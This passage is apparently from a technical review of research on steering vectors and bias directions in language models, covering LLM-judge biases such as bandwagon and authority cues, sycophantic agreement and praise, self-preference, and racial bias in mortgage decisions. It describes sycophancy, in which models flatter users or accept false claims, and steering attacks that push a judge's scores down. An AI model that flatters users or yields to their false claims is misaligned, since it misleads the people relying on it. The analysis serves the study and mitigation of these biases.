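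These results show roughly the most a direction can do within the limits. At its strongest, the bandwagon direction shifts Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 3.43 points, while the reviewers' note shifts them by 1.66. The average clean score in this test is 5.71, so if all the movement is downward, steering lowers it to about 2.3. The rank correlation falls to 0.58. Steering this strongly exaggerates bandwagon bias more than it reproduces it. A closer test would set the steering strength to shift scores by 1.66 points and check whether the same answers lose points as when the judge reads the note.

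### Steering at the last layer

For five of the six bias types that Xu and colleagues test by steering, the largest shift comes from layer 31, the last layer of Llama. At that point, the model only has to rescale the activation and turn it into token probabilities. Leaving the rescaling aside, steering changes the product for each token y from λ · γ(y) to

(λ + αv) · γ(y) = λ · γ(y) + αv · γ(y)

The added term is the same for every answer the judge reads. Suppose v · γ is 0.02 for the token "3" and −0.02 for the token "6". A strength of 75 then adds 1.5 to the product for "3" and subtracts 1.5 from the product for "6", which makes a 3 about 20 times more likely relative to a 6. This fixed shift toward one digit tells us little about how the judge processes a reviewers' note.

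Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a similar problem with multiple-choice answers. They extracted a direction from questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". Then they gave the letters new meanings and steered with the same direction. With the original meanings, the push towards the target answer was 4.63. After one reassignment, the push towards the original letter was still 3.00, while the push towards the original meaning was −0.33. The effect appeared mainly in later layers, and it carried over when they replaced A, B and C with 1, 2 and 3.

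The result depends on the task, since on another dataset of moral judgements the direction mostly followed the meaning. But it raises the possibility that a late bias direction in a judge partly represents "output a smaller digit". Reversing the scale, so that 1 is the best score, would test this. The problem affects Gupta and colleagues' experiment less because the cue's letter and the correct letter vary between questions, so a fixed preference for B, for example, can't correct an answer that should be C.

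Steering in the middle of the network gives better evidence. At layer 15, steering along Xu and colleagues' logistic classifier direction for bandwagon bias shifts scores by 1.74 points at a strength of only 5.70, and every output is still a valid score. This shift is close to the effect of the note itself, and half the network still processes the change.

### What random directions rule out

Any large enough disturbance might change a model's output, so Xu and colleagues replace each bias direction with five random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and strength. The random vectors shift scores by 0.14 to 0.31 points on average, while the bias directions shift them by 0.85 to 3.43, about 6 to 11 times as much. Xu and colleagues describe the difference as at least an order of magnitude, but this is true only of the bandwagon direction.

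This is good evidence that the direction matters, but random vectors are a weak comparison because they are nearly perpendicular to everything the model represents. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts.

Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each vector so that they all changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They compared their vector, whose effect was 4.23, with three groups of 320 alternatives. The table gives the 95th percentile of the effects in each group.

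| Alternative vectors | 95th percentile of effect |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 |
| Random directions within the eight main axes of variation | 3.84 |
| Same example pairs, with positive and negative swapped at random | 4.12 |

After this adjustment, some random directions had more than half the effect of the real direction. Vectors from randomly swapped pairs had the largest effects, and four of them had a larger effect than the real direction. But many of the swapped-pair vectors were partial copies of the real direction. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four with larger effects all had cosines above 0.8.

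*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors for various behaviours with three controls: random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors matched for their effect on unrelated prompts. The real vectors changed behaviour by 0.124 on the study's scale, while the effects of all three controls were near zero. Matching vectors for their effect on unrelated prompts therefore doesn't always narrow the gap between real and control vectors. We don't know how much of the 6- to 11-fold difference for Xu and colleagues' judges would remain after such matching.

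Another useful comparison would be with a vector derived from answers that contain real errors. If it shifted scores as much as the bandwagon direction does, the bandwagon direction might mostly represent low quality.

### Removing bias from a judge

In the defence experiments, Xu and colleagues subtract each bias's direction from answers whose scores had fallen by at least 2 points. They report the share of the shift that this removes:

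1 − W₁(defended, clean) / W₁(biased, clean)

If a cue lowers scores by 3 points and steering brings the gap down to 1.2 points, the reduction is 60%.

| Bias type | Main test | Held-out folds | Rank correlation of at least 0.85 | Rewriting the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 62% | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Bandwagon | 61% | 51% | 38% | 9% |
| Refinement | 52% | 45% | 45% | 15% |

The main test uses the same answers that supplied the directions. The researchers also run a cross-validated test, in which they estimate the direction from four fifths of the affected answers and test it on the rest. The effect shrinks by only 7 to 10 percentage points, so overfitting explains little of it. Requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.85 reduces the effect more for authority and bandwagon bias.

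The last column shows the results when a language model rewrites the answer to remove the cue. Steering does much better, but the comparison is unfair. Deleting the reviewers' note would restore the clean answer exactly. Xu and colleagues exclude this option because a real user wouldn't know which cue was present, yet their steering relies on the same knowledge. They subtract the bandwagon direction only from answers they know contain a bandwagon cue, and only when they know the cue lowered the score.

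The percentages are also harder to interpret because the researchers chose answers with unusually low scores. Even a vector that scrambled the scores could bring their average closer to normal. Xu and colleagues report results for random directions only for attacks, so this explanation remains possible for the defence. The tests also don't show whether the same subtraction would inflate the score of a clean answer.

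### Repairing multiple-choice answers

Gupta and colleagues measure both the benefit and the harm of steering. Recovery is the share of flipped prompts on which the model answers correctly after steering. Preservation is the share of resisted prompts on which it still answers correctly. They try seven steering strengths and, for each model, choose the one with the highest recovery among those that keep average preservation at 90% or more. The directions come from datasets other than the one being tested.

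The last two columns below estimate how many answers steering repairs and breaks. Each estimate is a rate multiplied by the total number of flipped or resisted prompts, and is approximate because the rates are averages across datasets.

| Model | Strength | Recovery | Preservation | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4 | 20.1% | 94.8% | 740 | 620 |
| OLMo | 0.25 | 15.7% | 92.8% | 1,120 | 280 |
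| Gemma | 8 | 14.6% | 97.7% | 760 | 260 |
| Mistral | 0.1 | 13.2% | 90.4% | 740 | 540 |
| Llama | 0.1 | 7.4% | 96.4% | 440 | 240 |

Steering along a random direction at the same strength corrects less than 5% of errors in every model. The bias directions therefore have a specific effect, but steering along them leaves most errors uncorrected. On Qwen, where steering corrects the largest share of errors, it also breaks nearly as many answers as it repairs, because the model resists far more cues than it follows.

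Steering also causes errors on clean prompts. When the researchers removed the cues and applied the same steering to questions the models had answered correctly, accuracy fell to between 94% and 98%, compared with 99% for random directions. On Llama, the net gain on cued prompts is about 200 answers out of 12,686, or 1.6%. Even if Llama lost only 2% of its correct answers on clean prompts, constant steering would raise overall accuracy only if more than half of all prompts contained a cue. Gupta and colleagues suggest steering only when a detector finds signs of bias, which would avoid many of these errors.

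Subtracting also has a larger effect than adding here. It lowers the rate at which a model chooses the cue's letter by up to 42 percentage points, while adding raises it by at most 7. Part of the reason may be that a model counts as less biased even if it abandons the cue's letter for another wrong one. The comparison includes strengths up to 2, which is 20 times the strength that the researchers chose for Llama and Mistral.

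### Swapping directions in a judge

Both studies also steer with one bias's direction in place of another's.

Xu and colleagues take the layer and strength from an attack with one bias's own direction, and replace the direction with those of three other biases in turn. For bandwagon, the judge's own bandwagon direction shifts scores by 3.43 points, the other three by 1.38 on average, and random directions by 0.31. To compare the two studies, we can express a swapped direction's effect as a share of the own direction's effect, after subtracting the effect of a random direction from both:

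transfer = (swapped − random) / (own − random)

A value of 0 means another bias's direction does no better than a random one, and 1 means it works as well as the bias's own direction. For bandwagon, the value is (1.38 − 0.31) / (3.43 − 0.31) = 0.34.

| Experiment | Own | Swapped | Random | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama judge, authority | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Llama judge, bandwagon | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
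| Llama judge, diversity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Llama judge, refinement | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 29.2% | 21.9% | 0.8% | 0.74 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 18.5% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 0.63 |

In the judge, about a third of the effect transfers for every bias type. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases share a low-dimensional subspace in which each has its own direction. The figures are consistent with this, but several features of the test make it hard to tell how much the biases share.

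The authority row appears to mix two methods. According to the caption, all the results come from principal components at layer 31. But the 1.62 for authority matches the logistic classifier's result at layer 30, and the best principal component result for authority is 0.84, at layer 15. Using 0.84 as the own effect raises transfer from 0.35 to 0.79. The other three rows match the caption.

A larger problem is that an attack adds a direction to clean answers, which have no bias to change. Swapping the bandwagon direction into an authority attack shows whether it can lower scores as much as the authority direction, at a strength tuned for the authority direction. The swap doesn't show whether the bandwagon direction affects the judge's reaction to missing citations. To test that, the researchers would have to subtract the bandwagon direction from answers with missing-citation notes, as in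 the toy example with judges A and B, but their defence experiments use only each bias's own direction.

The averages may also hide large differences between pairs. At layer 31, the diversity direction shifts scores by 2.65 points at a strength of 58.20, and the refinement direction shifts them by 1.13 at 35.53. The bandwagon test uses a higher strength, 75.75, and Xu and colleagues find that the shift almost never shrinks as the strength increases. If both directions keep at least their earlier effects, they contribute at least 3.78 to the total of 4.14 for the three directions (3 × 1.38). That leaves at most 0.36 for the authority direction, about the same as a random vector.

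By this calculation, the diversity direction reproduces at least 75% of the bandwagon direction's effect, and the authority direction almost none. This assumes that the attacks and swaps used similar answers, which may not be true, because Xu and colleagues ran the swaps on answers that the target bias's cue had affected. Bandwagon and diversity are also the two negative biases that occupy separate regions on the late-layer map, so they may be easy to tell apart and still have much the same effect on the score.

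### Swapping directions in question answering

Gupta and colleagues test this more directly by subtracting one bias's direction from prompts on which a different cue swayed the model. On Llama, subtracting a bias's own direction recovers 29.2% of the errors and subtracting another bias's direction recovers 21.9%, a transfer of 0.74. On Qwen, transfer is 0.63. In both models, each bias's own direction works best on average, but the biases are far from functionally distinct.

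These values aren't directly comparable with the judge results, even though both studies used Llama-3.1-8B. One study measures changes in score and the other counts repaired answers, and putting the results on one scale doesn't remove that difference. A score can keep falling as steering gets stronger, while an answer is either correct or not. If moderate steering repairs most of the answers that steering can repair at all, a weaker direction will do nearly as well as a stronger one, and transfer will look high. The studies also extract directions from different contrasts, and one steers at a single layer while the other steers at all of them.

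The steering strength is a further concern on Llama. Gupta and colleagues run the swap test at 0.5, the strength with the highest recovery, instead of the 0.1 they use in the debiasing test. Since recovery is much higher at 0.5, they would have chosen it for debiasing too if it had met the 90% limit. So steering at 0.5 breaks more than a tenth of the answers that Llama had right.

Some of the transfer may therefore come from lucky guesses. A direction that only made the model abandon its answer and guess among the other three would correct a third of the flipped answers by chance, more than the 29.2% that Llama recovers with a bias's own direction. Random directions recover almost nothing, so not every vector has this effect, but directions for several biases might. Preservation rates for the swapped directions would show how much of the 21.9% comes from guessing. Guessing is less of a concern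 for Qwen, because the swap test uses the same strength as the debiasing test, at which the model keeps 94.8% of its correct answers.

### Low cosines, high transfer

With that reservation, the Llama result shows that bias directions can be geometrically distinct without being functionally distinct. The mean cosine between Llama's directions for different biases is 0.07. If steering worked only through the part of a vector that lies along the target bias's own direction, and its effect were proportional to that part, transfer would be around 0.07, but it is 0.74. Qwen's directions are much more alike, with a mean cosine of 0.34, yet its transfer is slightly lower than Llama's.

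As in judge A, Llama's bias directions may contain a small shared component that influences the answer, along with larger components that reflect the type of cue and have little effect. Alternatively, the overlap could be concentrated in a few layers, so that it barely shows in the cosine of the joined vectors. Swapping directions one layer at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* also reports that different vectors can have the same effect, and that even perpendicular changes to a steering vector can leave its effect on behaviour the same. Its experiments cover five traits in the middle layers of two models. By contrast, in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the vectors from randomly swapped pairs closely followed their cosine with the original (a rank correlation of 0.94). The two findings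 are compatible. A vector with a high cosine to an effective one will probably work too, but a low cosine is weaker evidence that a vector will fail, because a dissimilar vector may work in a different way.

The most revealing swap on Llama would be between post hoc and suggested answer, whose directions have a cosine of −0.25. Subtracting one direction should make the other bias slightly worse if the geometry determines the effect, but subtracting either should reduce both biases if the directions share a small component that influences the answer. Gupta and colleagues report only the average over all pairs, so we can't tell which happens.

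## Evidence from sycophancy, self-preference, reasoning errors and demographic bias

On Llama, bias directions with low cosine similarity had surprisingly similar effects. Studies of other biases can help show whether this is typical or results from the cues and models in the two central studies. Most also use a difference of means, but they take the means over different examples, and some don't compare bias types.

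### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user, or flattery. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true one. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true. The researchers used nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts, keeping only questions the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations recorded at the end of a sentence and subtracted the average for all other examples.

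In Qwen3-30B, which has 48 layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement have a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine then falls to about 0.07 at layer 25, a relative depth of 0.52. The directions partly realign from layer 30 onwards. The direction for praise has a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, show a similar pattern.

The separation of praise isn't very surprising, because replies with and without flattery contain different words. The two kinds of agreement are more interesting, but they could separate even if they share most of what drives them. Suppose one axis is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if not, and a second axis is s if the reply is correct and 0 if not. If all four combinations are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives directions proportional to these:

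sycophantic agreement: (1, −s)
genuine agreement: (1, s)

Their cosine is (1 − s²) / (1 + s²), which is 1 when s is 0 and falls to 0.07 when s reaches 0.93. A model that represents agreement in its early layers and correctness by its middle layers would therefore produce the observed drop, even though both behaviours would still use the same agreement axis.

Steering seems to separate the behaviours more convincingly. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the targeted behaviour and for the other behaviour that changed most.

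| Model and direction | Target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

However, a single shared "agree more" direction could also pass this test for the two kinds of agreement, because the unsteered model already agrees with every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers add the direction for sycophantic agreement and subtract the one for genuine agreement. If both were the same direction, adding it would raise agreement only with false claims, since agreement with true claims is already at its maximum. Subtracting it would mainly lower agreement with true claims, since agreement with false ones is already near zero.

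A harder test on TruthfulQA leaves more room for change, because Qwen3-30B agrees with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changes sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and steering along the direction for genuine agreement changes genuine agreement 2.9 times as much. This is better evidence that the two directions are at least partly distinct in function. Results on SYCON-Bench, a set of longer conversations, are mixed. Steering towards sycophantic agreement makes the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement, but the number of times it reverses its position rises by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

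*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured the overlap between the ten main dimensions of variation in sycophantic agreement and the ten in factual agreement. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.32 when the researchers split the same examples at random. But the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, were only 24 degrees apart (cosine 0.91). The study's steering direction also lay about equally in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic one and 33% in the factual one. Subtracting the steering direction would therefore probably affect factual agreement as well as sycophantic agreement.

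### Facts and opinions

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) further divided sycophantic agreement into factual and opinion types. In the factual type, a model corrects a false claim but accepts it when the user pushes back. In the opinion type, it starts out neutral and then endorses the user's view. They used a standard from cognitive science called double dissociation, under which two processes are functionally distinct if each can be impaired without the other.

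The researchers collected 1,000 conversations for each type and model, half of them sycophantic. They trained probes on one type and tested them on both, then tested steering vectors across types in the same way.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on factual, own probe | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC on factual, opinion probe | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| AUROC on opinion, own probe | 0.93 | 0.92 |
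| AUROC on opinion, factual probe | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, factual and opinion sycophancy barely separate, and each type's steering vector works about as well on the other type as on its own. In Llama, a type's own vector changes the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points and opinion sycophancy by 59. The other type's vector changes them by 11 and 19 points, so roughly half of the effect transfers for factual sycophancy and a third for opinion sycophancy. Baez and colleagues did not subtract the effect of random directions, so the true transfer may be lower. Even without that correction, it is well below the 0.74 that Gupta and colleagues found on the same Llama model.

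A single probe can detect two types of bias even when the cosine between their directions is low. In Llama, one probe trained on a mixture of factual and opinion sycophancy reached an AUROC of 0.92 on each, as good as the specialised probes. This is possible because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of about 0.7 with each of them. For steering, separate vectors worked modestly better. A combined vector lowered factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%, while two vectors with separately chosen strengths lowered them to 9% and 7%. Some of that gain may come from the researchers having more settings to search with two strengths.

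*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that three modes of sycophancy share a dominant direction and differ only in components that vary less. Removing the directions for a mode changed the model's sycophantic behaviour by less than 7%. The study concludes that the model represents sycophancy redundantly, so a direction can summarise a behaviour without being necessary for it. If this is common, a bias's persistence after another bias's direction is removed isn't strong evidence that the two are separate, since the bias may also persist after its own direction is removed.

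### A judge's preference for its own work

A judge is sometimes right to favour its own answers, because they may be better. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then judged which summary in each pair was better. The researchers used the majority vote of three other models as the correct answer and discarded pairs where Llama's choice depended on the order of the summaries.

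They built one kind of vector from the mean difference between biased and unbiased examples, and another by adjusting a vector until it made the desired choice more likely. They steered with these vectors at around layer 14, a relative depth of 0.44. The table shows the share of votes that changed. Ideally, the first column would be 100% and the other two 0%.

| Vector | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
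|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Mean difference, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

Steering with the mean-difference vectors reverses nearly all of Llama's votes for itself, justified or not, and leaves most of its votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. When authorship is hidden, steering corrects 97% of the unjustified votes for itself but also reverses 87% of the justified ones. Steering therefore makes the judge less accurate unless at least 47% of its votes for itself are unjustified, even before counting the correct votes for GPT-3.5 that steering also reverses.

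Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference involves several directions or isn't linear. A simpler explanation for the mean-difference vectors is that they represent choosing the other summary. In every biased example, Llama chooses its own summary. If it chooses GPT-3.5's in most of the unbiased examples, the subtraction captures which summary Llama chooses rather than whether the choice is justified. Nobody extracted a separate direction for justified self-preference, so the results don't show whether it is geometrically distinct from the unjustified kind. They do show that one vector can affect both almost equally.

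Self-preference may also depend partly on labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues to authorship and found no significant self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. Explicit labels did sway the judges. If self-preference does depend on labels, it would resemble the prestige cue, where the judge reacts to a name above the answer. But labels can't fully explain the results on Llama, because vectors from prompts that hid authorship worked at least as well as those from prompts that showed it.

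### Four families of reasoning error

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, report that cognitive biases correspond to "linearly separable directions" in activation space. Their benchmark has four families:

- **Judgement:** for example, an irrelevant number shifts an estimate.
- **Information processing:** for example, the order of two products affects which one the model prefers.
- **Social:** the model uses a stereotype to answer a question that lacks the necessary information.
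- **Response:** the model tends to pick the first option in a list.

Each probe separates two kinds of prompts within one family. None distinguishes one family from another, so the probes are not evidence that the families have separate directions, though the phrase could suggest it.

In the first version of the experiment, only one of the two prompts included an instruction to avoid bias. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were over 99% accurate, even in the earliest layers. Huang and colleagues recognised that the probes were probably detecting the instruction. In the second version, both prompts contained guidance of the same form, but one recommended trusting a mental shortcut and the other warned against it. Average accuracy across layers was 99.8% for judgement, 98.2% for information processing, 93.9% for social bias and 99.2% for response bias.

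This is a better contrast, but the two prompts still contain different sentences. The early-layer test that revealed the first problem also counts against the new version. Accuracy for judgement averages 99.82% across 80 layers, so the errors at all layers add up to only 14.4 percentage points. Even if they all occurred at one layer, the probe would be about 86% accurate there. The labels also come from the prompt rather than the model's answer, so the probes can distinguish advice to trust a shortcut from advice to distrust it whether or not the model then makes the error.

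Steering doesn't separate the families either. A direction from the same family lowered the bias score (the share of biased responses) by 0.14 on average, and a direction from another family lowered it by 0.13. In a separate test at a steering strength of 1.5, learned directions lowered the score by an average of 0.12 and random ones by 0.11, so the similar effects across families are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. None of the eight comparisons between learned and random directions was statistically significant, and random directions did better in three of them. Huang and colleagues still write that the advantage of learned directions is "systematic and unidirectional", which those three results contradict.

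Random directions may reduce measured bias by damaging the model, since a model that can no longer answer properly can't consistently show a bias. In a preliminary test, steering at a strength of 0.5 cut accuracy on simple factual questions from 100% to 6.7%, and strengths of 1 or more cut it to zero. The paper reports a 26–32% reduction in bias with negligible harm to Llama, but the two results come from different strengths. Llama's large reductions came at strengths of 1.6 to 3.0, while the 25 benchmarks that showed little harm used 0.1. At 0.1, the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09.

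Huang and colleagues also report a cosine of about 0.01 between Llama's and Qwen's directions for the same family. This is weak evidence that the models represent biases differently. Training two models separately does not align their axes, so comparing their coordinates directly should give a cosine near zero even if their internal structures were identical. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by aligning the activations first.

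### Demographic bias before and after tuning

Gupta and colleagues left open whether Qwen's cluster of bias directions exists before alignment tuning. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) compared demographic bias vectors in Llama 2 7B before and after tuning. It built the vectors for gender, race and religion from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. The gender and race vectors were much more similar to each other in the tuned model than in the base model, and the religion vector was also more similar to both after tuning.

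Once the researchers had suppressed the model's refusals, the race vector also produced biased text about gender and religion. Tuning may have taught the model to refuse all such stereotypes, which would add a shared component to the three vectors and make the biases look more alike without changing the associations behind them. The evidence for transfer between biases consists of sample completions from one small model, so it can't show how strong the effect is.

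*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that successfully reducing one kind of stereotype frequently strengthened another. This suggests that demographic biases interact but don't simply share one direction, since reducing one should then reduce the others. Religious bias showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when researchers targeted other biases, but the benchmark has few examples for religion, so some of these changes may be noise.

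Some directions that seem to encode demographic bias may have little to do with demographics. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) tested steering on BBQ, which includes questions whose correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A direction for age bias lowered the rate of stereotyped answers by 0.030, more than any of 20 random directions, but a direction for religion did no better than random ones. The study also found that ordinary contrastive directions can act partly as confidence directions, which change how often the model commits to an answer. Two demographic directions could therefore have similar effects because both make the model more cautious.

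### Mortgage decisions and race

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied a case in which a model represents a cue but doesn't appear to act on it. They didn't compare bias types. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions.

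The average difference between paired activations grew from near zero in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as amplification, but the difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so over that range it seems to have grown mainly because all the activations grew.

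The researchers then added or subtracted this difference, multiplied by up to 40. In layers 18 to 24 of 48, moving White applicants towards the Black average turned nearly all of 32 approvals into denials. The reverse had much less effect, which the researchers describe as a directional bias. But their four tests aren't mirror images of one another. Suppose the vector simply makes denial more likely, and subtracting it makes approval more likely:

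| Original decision | Steering | Prediction | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Towards Black average | Denials | Nearly all change |
| Black name, approved | Towards White average | No change | Few change |
| White name, denied | Towards Black average | No change | Few change |
| Black name, denied | Towards White average | Approvals | Few change |

Only the last row is unexpected. Denied applicants may have been further from the threshold, which would make the same push too small to change the decision. Comparing applications equally close to the threshold would show whether the asymmetry remains.

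The strongest steering also changes activations far more than a name does. If the original difference is about 1% of an activation's size, multiplying it by 40 gives a shift of about 40%. As a placebo test, the researchers steered with vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race, and these vectors changed fewer decisions. But they were also shorter, and the researchers didn't rescale them, so we would expect them to have less effect anyway.

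The pattern varies between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering is most effective on applications with Black names and in later layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B it doesn't reliably change decisions. An equal approval rate is still weak evidence that the information is harmless. The researchers had another model search for prompts that would lower approvals for Black applicants in Gemma, and the most effective one produced approval rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names on new applications. Unlike the standard prompt, it gave Gemma a reason to use the information by telling it to consider the applicant's name.

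### Where the types separate and where they merge

The next table leaves out the mortgage study, which examines only one bias.

| Comparison | Model | Cosine | Does steering transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic and genuine agreement | Qwen3-30B | 0.99 early, 0.07 at layer 25 | Little, but starting rates limit the test |
| Sycophantic agreement and praise | Qwen3-30B | Below 0.2 | Little |
| Factual and opinion sycophancy | Gemma-3-12B | 0.84 | Almost completely |
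| Factual and opinion sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.11 | A third to a half |
| Justified and unjustified self-preference | Llama-3.1-8B | – | Almost completely |
| Families of reasoning error | Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B | – | Yes, but so do random directions |
| Race and gender bias | Llama 2 7B | Higher after tuning | Yes, in sample completions |

The model matters at least as much as the choice of biases. The same two kinds of sycophancy have nearly the same direction in Gemma but almost perpendicular directions in Llama. Gupta and colleagues also found low cosines in Llama, using quite different cues. Related biases may therefore have more distinct directions in Llama-3.1-8B than in most models, which would make it unrepresentative for studying whether biases are separate. Most of Xu and colleagues' geometric results come from this model.

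Bias types also don't consistently separate most in the late layers. The two kinds of agreement are furthest apart near the middle of Qwen3-30B and then become more alike, probably because the late layers prepare the output and both kinds lead the model to repeat what the user said. Bandwagon and diversity cues both lower the score, yet their maps in the Llama judge grow further apart in deeper layers. The two results could differ because the models differ, or because the bandwagon and diversity cues are worded differently, while the wording is largely the same for both kinds of agreement.

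## Evidence from predicting the verdict

Researchers have also used a judge's activations just before its verdict to predict whether a cue will change that verdict. This work bears on whether the judge first assesses an answer's quality and the cue then overrides that assessment, or whether the judge combines quality and cue in a single signal from the start.

### Detecting a cue and predicting its effect

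Xu and colleagues tested classifiers on two tasks using Llama-3.1-8B's activations. In cue detection, the classifier separates clean answers from answers with a negative cue. In outcome prediction, it predicts whether the judge's score will be at least one point lower than for the clean version. Their full pipeline uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and reached an AUROC of 0.97 in cue detection but only 0.84 in outcome prediction.

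According to Xu and colleagues, the gap arises because nearly every cue leaves a trace in the activations, but only some cues lower the score. This fits the result for the negative sentiment cue, which barely changes Llama's scores. A monitor that raised an alarm at every cue would therefore produce many false alarms.

Because scores are whole numbers, a cue can influence the judge without changing the score. Suppose a judge rounds an internal rating. A cue that lowers the rating from 5.6 to 5.4 changes the score from 6 to 5, but one that lowers it from 5.4 to 4.6 leaves the score at 5. Predicting the outcome would therefore be harder than detecting the cue even if every cue influenced the judge, so the gap between the two doesn't measure how many cues the judge ignores.

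The next table compares the AUROC of four ways of predicting the outcome. The unseen benchmarks are SocialMaze, BBQ and GPQA, which the researchers kept out of training.

| Predictor | Whole test set | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, all features | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Linear, bias directions only | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Linear, main components of activations | 0.84 | – | – |
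| GPT-4o-mini reading the text | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The simple linear predictor transfers best, and its AUROC stays between 0.80 and 0.83 when the researchers hold out other sets of three benchmarks. They conclude that the bias directions are the part of the signal that generalises. But a predictor that uses the main components of the activations and no bias directions does nearly as well on the whole test set.

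The comparison with text is also uneven, because GPT-4o-mini had no training examples and no information about how this judge behaves. A text classifier trained on the same outcomes could learn that a bad-reviews note lowers Llama's scores far more than a change of tone does. The activations are computed from the prompt, so a good enough reader of the text could in principle predict everything the activations predict.

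The predictor gives little evidence about whether bias types are separate. At each layer, it uses projections onto two directions, one from a linear discriminant and one from a logistic classifier, rather than two for each bias type. A signal pooled over all the cues is apparently enough for an AUROC of 0.82 on new benchmarks. Adding separate directions for each bias type would show whether they improve the prediction.

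### What the average precision hides

Xu and colleagues also report average precision, which is 0.98 for the full pipeline and 0.97 for the linear predictor on unseen benchmarks. Precision is the share of selected examples that are positive, and average precision is its mean as the selection grows to include every positive example. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of positives in the data. Here the positives are the prompts that get a fair score, which are the large majority, so a random ranking would also score high.

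A predictor can have a high average precision here without separating the classes well. The text detector's average precision is 0.94, although its AUROC is only 0.63. If its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, those two numbers imply that about 90% of the prompts are positive. Random guessing would then have an average precision of about 0.90.

Finding the unfair scores is much harder. Under the same assumptions, if 100 of 1,000 prompts get a lowered score, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.84 can catch 70 of them. But it also flags about 170 of the 900 fairly scored prompts, so only 29% of its flags are correct.

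The 90% figure also means the test set probably includes many prompts without a negative cue, which a classifier can get right just by detecting that there is no cue. Negative cues lower Llama's scores by 0.70 points on average. If every test prompt had a negative cue and only one in ten lost points, those prompts would have to lose 7 points each on average. That is hardly possible when clean answers average 5.84 on a scale that starts at 1.

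Suppose 50 of 100 prompts are clean, 40 have a cue that does nothing, and 10 have a cue that lowers the score. A perfect cue detector with no information about outcomes ranks the 10 above all the clean prompts and ties them with the other 40. Its AUROC for predicting outcomes is (50 + 20) / 90 = 0.78, not far below 0.84. Testing only on prompts with a cue would remove this advantage.

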